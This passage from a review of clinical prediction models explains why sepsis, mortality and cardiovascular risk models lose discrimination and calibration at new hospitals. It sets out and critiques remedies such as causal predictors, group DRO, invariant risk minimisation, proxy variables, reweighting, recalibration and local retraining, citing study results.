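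Tuttle and colleagues then evaluated the model hour by hour. The AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and the share of correct alerts fell from 14.5% to 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. When they simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUC was 0.53, barely better than chance. They suggest that early false alerts had muted later ones that would have come closer to the start of sepsis.

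Other hour-by-hour figures for the same Epic model are much higher. Wong and colleagues reported 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours, and the figure at Mass General Brigham was 0.84 within eight hours. Tuttle and colleagues' figure may be lower because they calculated a separate AUC for each hour after admission and averaged them. That average doesn't measure whether the model predicts higher risk soon after arrival, when sepsis is most likely. In their data, 72% of cases occurred within 12 hours of arrival.

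### Tests across many hospitals with one method

Studies that prepare every hospital's data the same way give a better estimate of how moving a model between hospitals affects its accuracy. In *Predicting Sepsis in Multi-Site, Multi-National Intensive Care Cohorts Using Deep Learning* (2021), Moor, Bennet and colleagues assembled 156,309 intensive care stays from five databases in the US, Switzerland and the Netherlands. They left out antibiotics, intravenous fluids and vasopressors as predictors, so that their models could not rely on signs that doctors had already started treatment. The table shows average results for the four databases with comparable data, with the frequency of sepsis adjusted to 17% in each.

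| | Same database as training | New database |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.847 | 0.761 |
| Share of alerts that are right, at 80% sensitivity | 39% | 29% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 3.7 hours | 1.75 hours |

The loss of accuracy is substantial, and it might have been larger if only one model had been transferred. For the new databases, Moor and colleagues used the highest score from several models, each trained on a different database. This did as well as or better than the best single model trained on another database, and nobody could have known in advance which model that would be.

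Some differences in definition remained. Where culture records were missing, Moor and colleagues identified suspected infection from repeated antibiotics. In one database where they could apply both definitions, only 69% of the cases that met either one met both.

Death in hospital is a more uniform outcome. Researchers used the eICU database to test mortality models at the ten US hospitals with the most eligible stays. They trained each model on 1,631 stays from one hospital and tested it at the other nine. The models used age, vital signs, laboratory results and whether the patient had come for planned surgery. The median AUC at a new hospital was 0.80, and the median change was only −0.018. In a quarter of the tests the AUC fell by at least 0.065, and in another quarter it rose by at least 0.032.

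Patient data differed significantly between every pair of hospitals, so a detectable difference does not mean that a model will fail. Part of the variation in AUC is also chance, because the researchers tested each model at its own hospital on only about 163 stays, which would include 6 to 15 deaths at typical death rates.

Calibration was a more consistent problem. The median calibration slope was 0.85, where 1 is ideal. A slope below 1 means that predictions are too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones.

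The researchers also compared African American, Hispanic and Asian patients, as one group, with all other patients. They counted a death as missed if the model had predicted a risk for that patient below the hospital's average death rate. The share of deaths missed differed between the groups by a median of 9 percentage points, and a model's AUC and calibration did not predict the size of the difference. Neither group consistently had a higher share of missed deaths.

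Chance probably inflated this figure, because the researchers measured the size of the difference regardless of its direction, and some groups were tiny, with only 74 patients in one hospital's first group. When the researchers pooled hospitals into four regions and trained on 5,000 stays, the median difference fell to 4 points, the median change in AUC was almost zero, and the calibration slope was 0.97. Larger training sets and the mix of hospitals may both have contributed to this improvement.

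### Models that kept much of their accuracy

*Medical history predicts phenome-wide disease onset* (Steinfeldt, Wild and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence that a model can work in another health system. The researchers trained a neural network on the medical histories of 502,489 people in UK Biobank to predict 1,741 diseases and other outcomes. Adding its output to age and sex improved the ranking of patients for 89% of these outcomes. They then applied the unchanged models to All of Us in the US, where the participants were more diverse (55% were White, compared with 95% in UK Biobank).

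The improvement over age and sex held for 1,115 of the 1,414 outcomes the researchers could test, or 79%. This was a demanding test because they refitted the comparison model to the American data but left their own model unchanged. Still, a model can lose accuracy and remain better than age and sex. The result also does not show that the predicted probabilities were correct. Since the outcomes were mostly recorded diagnoses, some of the improvement may come from identifying people who use healthcare often.

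Sepsis Watch, an alert system from Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, is a more direct example from hospital care. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* described its introduction in Duke's emergency department and noted that it still needed testing elsewhere. *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2024; final version 2025) reported a later test at Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. According to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, this test covered 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments.

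Sepsis Watch performed strongly when it moved from one emergency department to others, according to *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a 2026 review that describes such results as uncommon. Staying within emergency departments probably helped, since the Epic model's results suggest that sepsis is easier to predict there than on wards or in intensive care. The test was also not fully independent, because most of the study's authors worked at Duke.

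Foundation models for health records might transfer better because developers train them on very large collections of records before adapting them to particular outcomes. In *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records*, Zheng (2026) doubts this and argues that their accuracy drops sharply in unfamiliar settings. But Zheng's examples of losses between hospitals come from pneumonia detectors and ordinary risk models. Zheng says only that the behaviour of foundation models trained on coded records is poorly understood in new patient groups, and cites a review of 84 such models, which found that most evaluations gave little insight into their usefulness to health systems.

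These models may lose accuracy at a new hospital because they learn from the order and timing of tests, diagnoses and prescriptions, which depend on local habits as well as on illness. A model trained mostly on records from hospitals like the one in Boston could learn that a lactate test is routine, and then underestimate a patient's risk when a doctor in Memphis orders one.

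## Can a model be trained to work in populations it has not seen?

Developers often have no data from the hospitals that will use their model. They can still try to make it robust in advance, and most attempts follow one of four strategies:

- use only causes of the outcome as predictors;
- train on several populations and favour relationships that are the same in all of them;
- add proxies for hidden confounders;
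- train on more varied patients, or give extra weight to patients who are rare in the training data but common elsewhere.

### Using only causes of the outcome

Stained fingers predict lung cancer only while smokers keep using products that stain, whereas smoking causes cancer everywhere. A model restricted to causes should therefore be safer to move. The theory behind this idea concerns the worst case. It looks for the model f whose largest error, over a whole set of possible populations Q, is as small as possible:

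minimise over f: the maximum over Q of error(f, Q)

Suppose the set contains every population that results from changing the predictors by any amount, while the process that turns the direct causes into the outcome stays the same. Then the solution is the model based on the direct causes. A large enough change can break the link between the outcome and any other variable, so a model that relies on such a variable can make errors of any size.

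The theory assumes that the data include all the direct causes of the outcome, and that these causes produce it in the same way in the new population. A hidden confounder violates the first assumption. Even when both hold, the model that performs best in the worst case may be less accurate than other models in every real population.

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt tested the idea on 16 prediction tasks, 14 of them from TableShift. They sorted the variables using published research and, for intensive care, a doctor's advice. They counted a variable as a clear cause if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. A larger set added plausible causes, including those that the outcome may also affect. For hypertension, the clear causes were age, sex, race, diabetes and a history of smoking. Diet, exercise,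 alcohol and poverty were only plausible causes, partly because people may change their habits after a diagnosis.

| Task | All variables | Clear causes | Clear and plausible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 18 | 5 | 14 |
| Diabetes | 25 | 4 | 17 |
| Hospital readmission | 46 | 5 | 42 |
| Death in hospital, long intensive care stay | 7,491 | 5 | 1,445 |

In all 16 tasks, models that used every variable had the highest accuracy in the new population, within the margin of error. Their shift gap was no larger than that of models that used only the clear causes, and it was significantly smaller in seven tasks. Nastl and Hardt also identified consequences of the outcome in five tasks, and in all five, adding these to the causes improved accuracy in the new population.

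Using all variables, TableShift's LightGBM model correctly predicted hypertension status for 63.4% of overweight and obese people. Removing state of residence, which is on neither list of causes, significantly reduced accuracy in this group. Nastl and Hardt suggest that state of residence reflects socioeconomic conditions, which would make it a proxy for a hidden confounder.

Predicting death in hospital was the only task in which models trained only on the clear causes lost less accuracy in new patients than models trained on all variables, and they did so by predicting that every patient would survive. In TableShift, LightGBM lost more accuracy than a rule that always predicts survival, but it was still slightly more accurate among the new patients (88.3% against 87.6%).

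The intensive care tasks are a weak test of the theory because the only clear causes were age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight. Models restricted to these had no data on a patient's blood pressure or oxygen level, and in seven of the 16 tasks they did little more than give the most common answer. Models using the larger set of causes are a fairer comparison, but in 15 tasks their shift gap was indistinguishable from that of models using all variables. The study measured accuracy, so it does not show which variables keep predicted probabilities correct.

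### A reply, and what it takes for causes to win

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) argue that these results do not refute the theory because the data break its assumptions. They looked at three tasks (income, public health insurance and voting) in which models using all variables had an especially large advantage over models using only the supposed causes. Many supposed causes were among the variables whose relationship with the outcome changed most between populations, while many non-causal variables had a stable relationship with it. They conclude that Nastl and Hardt either mislabelled some variables or lacked data on confounders.

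A third possibility is that the comparison considers one variable at a time, while the theory guarantees stability only when a model takes all the causes into account together. A true cause can then look unstable because another cause has become more common, even if both are in the data. In the invented income example, in both populations obesity added 15 points to the risk of everyone who had it, but the difference in risk between obese and other people fell from 19 points to 16.

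Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation to show when causes do better. They generated the outcome as

y = ax + s(b · r) + noise

where x is the causal variable, r is a set of other variables, and s is 1 in training. When s stayed at 1, the model with all variables won. When s changed to −1, which reverses the relationship between r and y, the model with only x won.

The formula also shows where the balance tips. Suppose x and r are independent, the noise has a variance of 1, and the r variables contribute a variance of B to the outcome in training. In a new population, the average squared error is:

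- 1 + (1 − s)²B for the model with all variables;
- 1 + s²B for the model with only x.

The first is smaller whenever s is above ½, so leaving out the unstable relationship helps only when it has lost more than half its strength. Most real shifts are not that severe, which may be why using all variables so often does better. But the simulation does not show that causes are the stable variables. In the formula, r helps to produce y just as x does, and x is stable only because the researchers made it so.

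The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Nastl and Hardt accept the theory but doubt that its assumptions hold in data like theirs, and Machlanski and colleagues explain why those assumptions might fail. When important causes are missing from the records, a developer gains little by deleting every variable that is not a cause.

Causal knowledge is more useful when a developer can foresee a particular change. Nastl and Hardt describe data on pneumonia in which patients with asthma had a lower risk of death because hospitals sent them to intensive care. A model trained on those data could classify such patients as safe to treat at home, where they would not get the care that had lowered their risk.

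### Causal penalties and published effects

A compromise is to keep all the variables but penalize the model for relying on those that do not look causal. *Causal Regularization* (2017) found that choosing the causes first and then training only on them reduced accuracy on heart failure and intensive care data, but penalizing the model this way did not. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) trained models on patients aged 75 or under and tested them on older patients. The causal model predicted well, but a version that also used non-causal variables predicted better.

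Bhasker, Kolbinger and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-CaRe*, offer a newer version of the penalty. An algorithm first searches the training data for variables that may be causes or that share a hidden confounder with the outcome. Training then minimises

prediction error + λ × average reliance on the remaining variables

where a larger λ makes the penalty stricter. In their simulated test, the outcome had two causes and one symptom. A further variable, similar to a quirk of hospital procedure, was strongly associated with the outcome in training but was pure noise in the test data. The score was F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value and has a maximum of 1.

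| Model | F1, training data | F1, new data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Neural network with the causal penalty | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression with selected causes only | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The penalty narrowed the gap in performance between training and new data only by making the model worse on the training data. It also made the model rely less on the symptom, which was as informative in the new data as in the training data. Given how the researchers generated the symptom, a rule that used only the symptom would have been right for about 98% of the new patients.

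Bhasker and colleagues' other tests do not involve a new population. In a simulated high blood pressure dataset of 100 patients, a strict penalty gave an F1 of 0.56, compared with 0.70 for a network with ordinary safeguards against overfitting. On real data from 500 seriously ill patients, they call their method's accuracy competitive, but they trained and tested it on random parts of the same dataset. The paper shows that a penalty can change which variables a model relies on, but it does not show that this improves predictions in other populations.

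Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Constrained and Uncertainty-Aware Cardiopulmonary Risk Prediction*, obtained better results by using published estimates of effect sizes. They used data from a lung cancer screening trial of 53,452 heavy smokers and former smokers at 33 US hospitals. They trained a model to predict cardiovascular death at each hospital and tested it at the other 32. They fixed nine of each model's 13 coefficients at published values and kept the other four within published ranges. These constraints raised the average AUC at the other hospitals from 0.656 to 0.725. The calibration slope was between 0.80 and 1.25 for 28 of the 33 models, compared with eight without constraints.

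Most of this gain probably comes from having more information rather than from removing confounding. A single hospital's data included few deaths, while the published effects summarize much larger studies. When Lai and colleagues trained on all 33 hospitals together, models without constraints ranked patients equally well. The hospitals had also recruited patients for the same trial, so they probably differed less than hospitals usually do.

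The constraints also seem to counteract confounding. In a second group of 6,814 adults, treatment and chronic illness distorted the link between cholesterol and death. Some unconstrained machine-learning models predicted that lowering cholesterol would increase the risk of death for nearly everyone. The constrained model predicted that lowering LDL cholesterol by 1 mmol/L would multiply the risk by 0.865, close to the 0.86 found in randomized trials. Such a model should be safer where fewer people take cholesterol drugs, though the study did not test that directly.

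### Training for stability across several populations

Instead of deciding which variables are causes, a developer can look for relationships that hold in every training population. R₁, R₂ and so on denote a model's average error in each one. Three methods replace ordinary training, which minimises the average error over all patients:

- Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) minimises the largest error: max(R₁, R₂, …).
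- Risk extrapolation (REx, of which VREX is the usual version) also penalizes differences between the errors: R₁ + R₂ + … + λ × variance(R₁, R₂, …).
- Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features whose best use is the same everywhere. In practice, it minimises R₁ + R₂ + … + λ × (D₁² + D₂² + …), where D is how quickly the error in a population would change if all the model's scores were multiplied by a number slightly above 1.

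In a logistic model, the invariant risk minimization (IRM) penalty is zero when multiplying the predicted log-odds by a constant would not improve the fit in any training population. This is similar to requiring a calibration slope of 1 in each of them.

All three methods compare training populations, so with only one they reduce to ordinary training. The largest error is the only error, the variance is zero, and ordinary training already finds the best scale. Researchers therefore could not use these methods on TableShift's hypertension data, in which everyone of normal weight or below forms a single training population.

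Group DRO offers a useful guarantee against subgroup shift. If a model's error is at most 20% in each training group, it is at most 20% in any mixture of those groups. The guarantee does not cover groups that were absent from training. The method can also focus on a group whose outcomes are simply harder to predict, and lose accuracy in other groups for little benefit.

A hidden confounder can make group DRO, REx and IRM learn the same wrong slope as ordinary training. In the linear example from Reddy and colleagues, the slope of Y against X is +0.45 within each training population, but ordinary training on both gives −1.07. At that slope, the model has the same error in both populations because they are mirror images of each other. Group DRO cannot reduce the larger error any further, and REx's variance penalty is zero. IRM's penalty is also zero because rescaling the predictions would not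 reduce the error in either population.

If the populations were less symmetrical, the penalties would not be zero, but X and Y would still have no stable relationship for the methods to find. A strong penalty could then stop the model from using X at all, even though X is informative within each population.

Results on real data are consistent with these limits. In TableShift, no robust method closed the gaps. Nastl and Hardt tested IRM, REx and three related methods on the eight tasks that had enough training populations, including readmission and both intensive care outcomes. None of the five did better than ordinary training that used the clear and plausible causes of the outcome as inputs.

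Clinical studies with many sites also found little benefit from domain generalization methods. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) compared eight such methods on medical images and on records from more than 200 US hospitals. The methods did not consistently beat ordinary training on the images, though some brought limited gains on the hospital records when the researchers artificially created particular shifts. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023) found no noticeable benefit from such methods in intensive care data from Europe and the US.

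### Adding proxies for a hidden confounder

A hidden confounder Z causes concept shift because the risk at given predictors X is an average over Z, weighted by P(Z | X), and these weights change between populations. If the model also has a proxy W for Z, the weights become P(Z | X, W). The better W predicts Z, the less these weights can change. A perfect proxy would remove this source of concept shift.

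Real proxies are imperfect. Suppose the records for the two earlier invented populations, in which 50% and 90% of people have low incomes, include neighbourhood but not income. In both populations, 80% of people with low incomes live in deprived neighbourhoods, compared with 20% of people with high incomes.

| | Risk of hypertension, first population | Risk of hypertension, second population |
|---|---|---|
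| Obese, deprived neighbourhood | 53% | 55% |
| Obese, other neighbourhood | 45% | 52% |
| Not obese, deprived neighbourhood | 36% | 39% |
| Not obese, other neighbourhood | 27% | 34% |

A model trained on the first population without the proxy predicts 1,601 cases in the second, where there are 1,825. With the proxy, it predicts 1,678, which cuts the shortfall by about a third, from 224 to 147. About half of the remaining shortfall is among the quarter of people who live outside deprived neighbourhoods. The model predicts their risk as if most of them were well off, but in the second population most of them are not.

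Formal proxy methods try to estimate the distribution of the confounder. In the second population, 74% of people live in deprived neighbourhoods. If s is the share with low incomes, then 0.8s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.74, so s is 90%. Similar equations for the training data recover the risk in each income group, although nobody recorded income. The developer can then calculate the correct risks for the second population from its neighbourhood data, without outcome data.

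The calculation depends on several conditions:

- The link between the confounder and the proxy must be the same in both populations. If only 70% of people with low incomes lived in deprived neighbourhoods in the second population, the equation would put s at 75% instead of 90%.
- The proxy must be related to the predictors and the outcome only through the confounder. This fails if deprived neighbourhoods themselves raise blood pressure, for example because they have few places to exercise.
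- The proxy must be detailed enough. A yes-or-no variable cannot separate three income groups.
- Every income group in the new population must also be present in the training data.

The 80% and 20% figures are rarely known, so most methods infer them from further proxies, several training populations or extra assumptions. Prashant and colleagues set out conditions under which one additional variable is enough. These conditions are all hard to verify when the confounder is hidden, so adding the proxy as a predictor is often more realistic.

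### Deprivation in cardiovascular risk scores

Scores that estimate the risk of heart attack and stroke are the main practical example. Older scores use age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and diabetes, but nothing about a patient's circumstances. Dalton and colleagues (2017) tested one of them, the US Pooled Cohort Equations, on 109,793 Cleveland Clinic patients. The score underestimated risk for patients from disadvantaged neighbourhoods. It also ranked their risk less accurately, with an AUC-like measure of 0.70, compared with 0.80 in the most affluent neighbourhoods. An index of neighbourhood disadvantage explained 32% of the variation in event rates between neighbourhoods, while the score explained 10%.

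The same equations can err in the opposite direction in other populations. In Lai and colleagues' second group, which included adults from four racial and ethnic groups, the equations predicted 1.7 times as many events as occurred. A deprivation index could correct for differences between neighbourhoods, but it would not by itself remove an overall error of this size.

QRISK, a score for British general practice, has included neighbourhood deprivation since its first version in 2007. The deprivation index combines census data on unemployment, overcrowding, car ownership and home ownership. In the British patients used for the first evaluation, an older US equation from the Framingham study overestimated risk by 35%, while QRISK was almost exactly right on average. But its developers had also trained QRISK on British patients, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came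 from the deprivation index.

The American Heart Association's PREVENT equations, released in 2023, let doctors add two laboratory measurements and a deprivation index based on the patient's postal code. Adding all three improved the AUC-like measure by only about 0.005. The index may still be useful, because its main purpose is to keep predictions calibrated, which a ranking measure does not test. In the invented income example, a shift in the confounder hardly changed the AUC but made the predicted risks several points too low. The index should therefore be tested by checking calibration in both poor and rich neighbourhoods, including those in regions that supplied no training data.

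A deprivation index can also do harm if the outcome is a diagnosis that poorer patients are less likely to receive. The model would then learn that deprivation lowers the risk, as it did with access to care at clinics A and B. Heart attacks and deaths are less prone to this problem than hypertension because they go unrecorded less often.

### More varied patients

Training on data from more hospitals provides more patients, which reduces overfitting, and makes it more likely that some of them resemble patients in the new population. In *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, models trained on several databases lost less accuracy at a new one than models trained on one. They performed roughly as well there as the best single-database model, and a developer could not have known in advance which model that would be.

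Training on varied populations does not remove a hidden confounder, however. If a developer trains a model on both of the invented income populations, without income or neighbourhood as a predictor, the model predicts a 34% risk for people who are not obese. The true risk is 31% in the first population and 38% in the second. Training on both reduces the largest error from about 7 percentage points to about 4, but the prediction is still wrong in each population.

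### Weighting towards a broader population

A developer with data from only one hospital can try to imitate a broader population by giving some patients more weight. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* tested this on patients from six surgical centres in the US, Europe and Japan whose bowel cancer had spread to the liver. Among patients treated with surgery alone, the share alive without a recurrence after five years ranged from 22% to 62% across centres.

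The method has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary model at one centre and use it to predict each patient's risk of recurrence.
2. Divide the patients into eight groups by predicted risk.
3. Estimate how large each group would be in a broader population, using the average and spread of recurrence reported in a meta-analysis.
4. Retrain the model, weighting each patient by the group's share of the broader population divided by its share of the training data.

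If a group makes up 10% of the training data but 20% of the broader population, each patient in it counts twice.

The researchers judged calibration by the average difference between predicted and observed risk. Without weighting, a model trained at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore was off by less than 10 percentage points at two centres with similarly high recurrence, but by nearly 35 points in Graz, Austria, where recurrence was much rarer. Among patients who had surgery alone, weighting improved average calibration at the other centres for models from three of the five training centres, and this rose to four of the five among patients who also had chemotherapy. The improvements ranged from about 5% to more than 50%, and discrimination hardly changed.

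The evidence is modest. The main test (p = 0.037) used ten training groups, and their models were tested on many of the same patients. The improvement of more than 50% came from a training group of only 70 patients. All the patients had the same disease, and the researchers caution that the results may not apply to others.

Their explanation for the improvement, that the weights correct concept shift, is also doubtful. Each weight depends only on a patient's predicted risk, and therefore only on the recorded predictors. If 40% of patients with certain predictors had a recurrence, counting every patient in that group twice still gives 40%. Weights of this kind therefore cannot make a model predict a lower risk for patients in Graz who have the same predictors. They can still change which patients the model fits best, which matters when it is too simple to fit everyone well.

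## How should a hospital or insurer test and adapt a model before using it?

A local team can find many of a model's problems before any doctor acts on its scores. One workable sequence is:

1. Write down what the model is for, who will respond to it, and what results would lead the team to reject it.
2. Compare local patients, measurements and outcome definitions with those behind the training data.
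3. Run the model silently, so that it produces scores that no clinician sees.
4. Measure discrimination, calibration and the consequences at the chosen threshold.
5. Repeat the measurements in each important subgroup, with confidence intervals.
6. Use the model as it is, adapt it and test it again on other patients, or reject it.

The comparison in step 2 should cover how often each predictor is missing, how quickly test results arrive and how patients are classified as having the outcome. If doctors miss many cases, the team also needs a sample of patients whose true condition it has measured. Otherwise, it may adapt the model to the gaps in its own records.

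A silent run shows how well the model performs with the data available at the time of each prediction. Old records can't show this reliably, because they include some diagnoses and results that staff entered late. An insurer can do a similar test by reconstructing the claims it held on a past date, running the model on them, and comparing the scores with the following year's outcomes.

### Counting the consequences of a threshold

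Results at a threshold are easiest to judge as numbers of patients. In the sepsis study by Tuttle and colleagues, the model would flag about 140 of every 1,000 hospital stays. Of those, 20 would involve sepsis, and the model would miss about 12 other sepsis cases. The timing of alerts also matters for staffing. In the first two hours of a stay, 13.6% of predictions reached the alert threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later.

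Whether such an alert is worth having depends on how many false alerts the hospital will accept to find one case. Net benefit combines the two:

net benefit = true alerts per patient − (false alerts per patient ÷ acceptable false alerts per true one)

If the hospital accepts nine false alerts per true one, the net benefit is 20/1,000 − (120/1,000)/9, or about 0.007. That is as valuable as finding about seven cases per 1,000 stays with no false alerts. If it accepts only five, the net benefit is −0.004, and the hospital would be better off without the alert. Because this choice alone can reverse the conclusion, the team should agree on the acceptable number before it sees the results.

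### How few events a subgroup contains

Suppose a hospital runs a model silently for 4,000 stays, and 5% of patients have the outcome. One subgroup makes up a tenth of the patients.

| | All patients | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| Stays | 4,000 | 400 |
| Patients with the outcome | 200 | 20 |
| Of these, flagged by the model | 120 | 12 |
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 60% (53% to 67%) | 60% (39% to 78%) |

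The model could be finding fewer than half of the cases in the subgroup even though the estimates are equal. Calibration is no easier to establish. If the model predicts 20 events in the subgroup and 20 occur, the true expected number could still be from about 12 to 31.

Narrowing the interval to 10 points either side would require about 92 events, or 1,840 patients from the subgroup, so the silent run would have to last more than four times as long. A hospital that can't wait can add data from earlier years or pool its data with similar hospitals, but it shouldn't treat a wide interval as evidence that the model works equally well for everyone.

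A vendor's national subgroup test does not fully replace local testing. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* found that, even with the same model, the differences in error rates between Black and White patients varied from hospital to hospital within Maryland and within Florida. Some of that variation is probably due to chance, since small hospitals have few readmissions in each group.

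### Unfamiliar patients or a poor model?

When a model does badly at a new hospital, the patients there may be unlike those it was trained on, or it may be wrong even for familiar kinds of patient. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, proposed a way to separate the two:

1. Train an autoencoder on the development data, preferably on patients who were not used to train the risk model. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each patient's data into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original data from them.
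2. Put each outside patient's data through the autoencoder. A large reconstruction error means that the patient is unlike those in the development data.
3. Set a cutoff that 90% of the development patients fall below. Outside patients below it count as familiar and the rest as unfamiliar.
4. Measure the risk model's performance separately in the two groups.

The developers can share the trained autoencoder instead of patient records. The usual alternative, a logistic regression trained to tell the two datasets apart, requires access to both datasets and new training for every hospital.

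To check whether the model is still sound for its original hospitals, the developers can instead weight the outside patients so that the group resembles the development population.

The researchers tried this on 10,693 patients at five Dutch hospitals who had a heart valve replaced through a catheter. They trained a logistic regression on four hospitals to predict death within 30 days, tested it at the fifth, and repeated this until each hospital had been the test site. They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a death, 0 otherwise).

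| Hospital left out | Deaths (approximate) | Worse than in internal validation? | After weighting | Share of unfamiliar patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | Yes | Gap shrank or disappeared | Substantial |
| 2 | 70 | No | – | Small |
| 3 | 81 | Yes | Gap shrank or disappeared | Small |
| 4 | 78 | Yes | Gap shrank or disappeared | Substantial |
| 5 | 45 | Yes | Gap remained | Substantial |

At hospital 4, the model's error was moderate for most patients and rose sharply only in the tenth least similar to those in the training data, though an ordinary external validation would have suggested that the model was poor. Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that the model would be suitable for the hospitals that supplied its training data, provided that a warning system withheld predictions for very unusual patients. They would adapt it before using it at hospital 4, where many patients are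 unlike those in the training data.

Error was much higher among unfamiliar patients at all five hospitals, but the Brier score exaggerates such differences when the unfamiliar patients are also sicker. A perfectly calibrated model has a Brier score of about 0.02 for patients with a 2% risk and 0.07 for patients with an 8% risk. The researchers also found differences in AUC, which are better evidence of weaker predictions, but each hospital had only 45 to 81 deaths, leaving few in each subgroup.

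They suggest that the gap at hospital 5 remained because patients with the same predictor values died less often there. After weighting, the death rate was 2.8%, compared with 3.4% at the other hospitals. But the difference is only about 10 deaths, which could be chance, and a lower death rate would normally reduce the Brier score, not raise it. Doctors at hospital 5 also inserted the valve through the leg artery less often, in 56% of patients compared with 80% to 95% elsewhere.

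The method measures how familiar a patient is using only recorded predictors. A patient with an ordinary age, BMI and kidney function therefore looks familiar even if unrecorded poverty or poor access to care makes their risk quite different. The method can detect covariate shift for individual patients, but a shift in a hidden confounder would appear, at best, as unexplained error among patients who look familiar.

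### Choosing an adaptation

| What differs locally | Adaptation | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted odds are wrong by the same factor for everyone | Intercept recalibration | Some local outcomes |
| Predictions are too extreme or too cautious | Intercept and slope recalibration | More local outcomes |
| Only the frequency of the outcome (label shift) | Frequency correction | The frequency in both populations |
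| Only the mix of recorded predictors (covariate shift) | Often none, otherwise importance weighting | Local predictors, and similar patients in the training data |
| The risk at given predictors (concept shift) | Retraining or transfer learning | Many local outcomes |

**Recalibration** works on log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p):

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

Intercept recalibration fixes the slope b at 1 and estimates only the intercept a. Estimating both also corrects predictions that are too extreme. With a = 0 and b = 0.7, for example, a prediction of 80% becomes 73% and one of 5% becomes 11%. Neither method improves a poor ranking of patients. If the model overestimates risk in one subgroup and underestimates it in another with the same predicted risk, neither method can correct both errors.

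**Frequency correction** is valid under label shift. It multiplies each patient's odds by a constant:

new odds = old odds × [new frequency / (1 − new frequency)] ÷ [old frequency / (1 − old frequency)]

If the frequency rises from 10% to 20%, the constant is 0.25/0.111, or 2.25. A prediction of 30% has odds of 0.43. Multiplying those odds by 2.25 gives 0.96, so the corrected prediction is about 49%.

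Under label shift, the team can estimate the new outcome frequency without knowing the new patients' outcomes. For example, an alert with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity might flag 24% of the new patients. If their outcome frequency is f, then 0.8f + 0.1(1 − f) = 0.24, so f is 20%.

The same correction makes predictions less accurate under covariate shift. If the outcome is twice as common because the new patients are older, and the model already uses age, a patient with a 30% prediction still has a 30% risk. Raising the prediction to 49% would count age twice. A higher outcome frequency alone therefore doesn't justify the correction.

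**Importance weighting** uses the same kind of weights as the bowel cancer study, but for one new population. Suppose 20% of 1,000 training patients are old, compared with 80% of the new population. Each old patient gets a weight of 80/20, or 4, and each young patient gets 20/80, or 0.25. The weighted data match the new population's age mix, but they carry only about as much information as 308 equally weighted patients, because most of the weight falls on the 200 old patients.

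A hospital or insurer can also use the weights to forecast performance before it knows any new outcomes. In the earlier example of two age groups, the model was wrong for 23% of patients in the training population, and weighting would forecast 32% in the new one. The actual figure was 41%, because the error rate had also risen within each age group. Weights based on predictors don't account for such a change. Azizmalayeri and colleagues point out that they also cannot make up for kinds of patient missing from the data.

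**Retraining** is the main remedy for concept shift, unless the team can remove the cause, for example by recalibrating a monitor that gives different readings. Transfer learning needs fewer local patients because it starts from the old model. One common version minimises

error on local patients + λ × (sum of squared changes to the old coefficients)

where a large λ keeps the model close to the original. The transfer between the Medicaid programmes of Washington and Virginia had too many data problems to show how much this helps. If the concept shift comes from a hidden confounder, a retrained model learns the correct average risk for the current mix of patients, and the error can return when that mix changes.

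### An intensive care model moved from Amsterdam to Leiden

de Hond, Kant and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Readmission or Death After Discharge From the ICU*, tested a commercial model called Pacmed Critical. It estimates the chance that a patient will return to intensive care or die unexpectedly within seven days of moving to an ordinary ward. The developers had trained it at a university hospital in Amsterdam, where its AUC was 0.78, and it had the European safety certification known as a CE mark.

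The team had data on 10,052 admissions at Leiden's university hospital, of which 577 (5.7%) ended in readmission or death within a week. All the AUCs below are for patients from 2018 and 2019.

| Model | AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Original Amsterdam model | 0.72 (0.67 to 0.76) |
| Retrained on Leiden data from 2011 to 2015 | 0.79 (0.76 to 0.82) |
| Retrained on Leiden data from 2011 to 2017 | 0.79 (0.76 to 0.83) |

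Five years of local data were enough to restore the original performance, and two more years did not improve it further. Calibration was poor at first, but it was good for both the original and retrained models after recalibration with isotonic regression, a flexible method that replaces the straight line in the formula above with a series of steps. Recalibration was enough to correct the probabilities, but improving the ranking required retraining.

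Local data may not explain all of the improvement. The Leiden team also added predictors, including the patient's specialty and measures of illness severity, and did not report how much these predictors contributed.

De Hond and colleagues describe the two hospitals' patients as similar and consider the loss of accuracy hard to explain, but national registry data in their paper show some clear differences. Planned surgery accounted for 47% of admissions in Leiden and 36% in Amsterdam. The estimated risk of death was at least 30% for 14% of patients in Leiden and 26% in Amsterdam.

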